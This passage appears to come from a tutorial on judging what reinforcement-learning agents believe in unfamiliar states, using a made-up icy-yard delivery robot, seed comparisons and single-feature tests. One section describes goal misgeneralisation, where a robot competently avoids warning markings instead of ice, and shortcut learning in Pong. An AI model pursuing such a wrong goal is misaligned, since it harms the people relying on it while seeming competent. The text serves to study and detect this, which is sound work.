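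These numbers hold only if the placements are independent. Placing a deterministic robot at the same door twice adds no information, and testing six doors to one yard adds less than testing six doors to different yards. If errors within a yard have a correlation of 0.5, 60 placements spread evenly over ten yards provide only as much information as about 17 independent ones. The observer should also count errors separately for each kind of choice. If the robot crosses at one door in ten, 59 placements will include only about six crossings, the choices that matter most for safety.

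Showing that the inferred beliefs predict better than a baseline usually takes more data. Suppose the beliefs predict the agent's choice correctly in 170 of 200 states, and a baseline that repeats the nearest known choice is correct in 160. The two predictions differ in 30 states, where the beliefs are right 20 times and the baseline 10 times. If both were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real two-to-one advantage, the observer needs about 70 disagreements, or roughly 470 placements at this rate. She can avoid most of these placements by testing only states where the two predictions differ.

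### Retraining with other random seeds

A random seed fixes the network's starting weights and the other random draws in training. If agents trained with different seeds agree in visited states but disagree in a new one, their experience did not determine their beliefs there. In this made-up example, the observer reads each agent's crash probability from its critic. The detour returns 6, a crossing returns 10 or −10, and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

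| Seed | Crash probability, familiar yard | Crash probability, station yard | Choice at the station yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.005 | Cross |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.030 | Detour |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.090 | Detour |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.015 | Cross |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.060 | Detour |

All five robots take the detour at the familiar yard. At the station yard, the estimates differ by a factor of 18. Anyone who can read the first robot's critic can predict that it will cross there. But the observer can't explain that choice by what the robot learned about ice, since the other four learned the same thing.

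Seeds can also change which states an agent visits, so agents may disagree because they had different experience. To rule this out, the observer can train every agent on the same recorded transitions. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used a similar comparison, with agents that differed only in their starting weights, to detect unfamiliar conditions.

Agreement is harder to interpret than disagreement. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) treats agreement between several critics as a sign that an environment resembles the training ones, but it trains the critics to disagree elsewhere. Without such training, networks with the same architecture may agree because they share a bias. Brown and Young found that their agents generally followed an object's shape more than its colour, and attributed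 this to the type of network. Agreement between agents trained from only a few random seeds is also weak evidence. If the agents from five seeds all choose the detour, up to 45 percent of seeds could still produce agents that choose otherwise (at 95 percent confidence). With ten seeds, the figure is 26 percent.

Some agents already train two critics side by side, and comparing them provides a warning sign that takes less compute. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how much the two critics disagreed early in training on 18 simulated control tasks. This disagreement accounted for 77 percent of the variation between tasks in how much value estimates differed across ten seeds. It can therefore identify tasks with unstable value estimates, but the result doesn't show that it can identify unfamiliar states within a task.

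### Changing one feature at a time

Even if agents from every seed make the same choice, they may all be reacting to something that merely accompanied the danger in training. In the Atari game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball. Blüml and colleagues describe earlier work showing that agents learn to judge the ball's position from this paddle. Maps of the image regions that influence such an agent highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agent appears to be watching the ball. Changing the game reveals the shortcut, for example by freezing the opponent whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

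Suppose every icy yard in the robot's training had yellow warning markings and no dry yard did. The observer can separate the ice from the markings in a simulator.

| What the robot reacts to | Ice without markings | Markings without ice |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | Detour | Cross |
| Markings | Cross | Detour |
| Either one | Detour | Detour |
| Only both together | Cross | Cross |

She should add a control, such as repainting a wall, because any unfamiliar change might disrupt the network's behavior. Blüml and colleagues include a change of this kind, moving the shields in Space Invaders sideways by one or three pixels.

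A robot that reacts to the markings may still believe that marked yards are dangerous, which was true in training, or it may have learned to avoid markings for their own sake. The second case is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. If the robot takes its reward function as an input, the observer can distinguish these explanations by lowering the crash penalty to almost nothing. A robot that expects crashes should then cross, while one that avoids markings for their own sake should not.

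*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest mean return is vulnerable to goal misgeneralization when situations that separate the intended goal from the wrong one are rare, because a policy with the wrong goal then loses very little on average. It recommends training to minimise the largest regret, which is the gap between the agent's return and the best achievable return.

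Training for static CVaR instead of mean return can strengthen a robot's incentive to learn about unmarked ice while removing its incentive to stop avoiding harmless markings. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and a robot that follows the markings takes a detour, which returns 6, on at least a tenth of mornings. If it also crashes on unmarked ice on 0.2 percent of mornings, when a detour would have returned 6, its mean return falls by 0.032 and its CVaR by 0.32. If it instead makes a needless detour around markings on 0.2 percent of mornings, its mean falls by 0.008 but its CVaR doesn't change, because the worst tenth of its returns are already all 6.

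Changing one feature at a time can miss problems that arise only when features are combined. The agent at the roundabout was familiar with cars and with bicycles, but not with a mixture of the two. With six features that are each present or absent, changing one at a time takes seven placements, including the original, while testing every combination takes 64. The observer should at least test the combinations she expects the agent to meet.

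Training history can help an observer choose which features to test. Some of Brown and Young's agents trained on one object and then on another, and the features of the first still influenced their choices. A model that used the whole history predicted their preferences better than one that used only the last stage. An observer who knows only a robot's latest training may therefore overlook the cue it follows.

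### When to withhold the attribution

The observer should not attribute a belief about a new state when retrained agents disagree there, when no single probability fits the agent's choices there, or when her predictions do no better than assuming the agent repeats its choice from the nearest familiar state. If a prediction fails, she may have inferred the wrong belief in the familiar states, or the agent may not carry that belief over to the new one. The failure alone doesn't show which.

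She can still report what she knows:

| Finding | What to report |
|---|---|
| Seeds disagree | This agent's choice, and how many retrained agents share it |
| Choices in the new state fit no single probability | The choices, each with the offer that produced it |
| The agent follows a cue | The cue, and any belief about the cue that further tests support |
| Predictions only match the baseline | The baseline's accuracy, with no claim about beliefs |
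| Different beliefs in the identified set imply different choices | Every choice that remains possible |
| Nobody has been able to place the agent there | The beliefs inferred elsewhere, and the untested assumption that would extend them |

For the robot with seed 1, she might write, "The robot's choices in yards it has crossed fit a crash probability between 0.02 and 0.05. It crosses the station yard, but three of five robots with the same training take the detour, so we don't attribute a crash probability to it for that yard."
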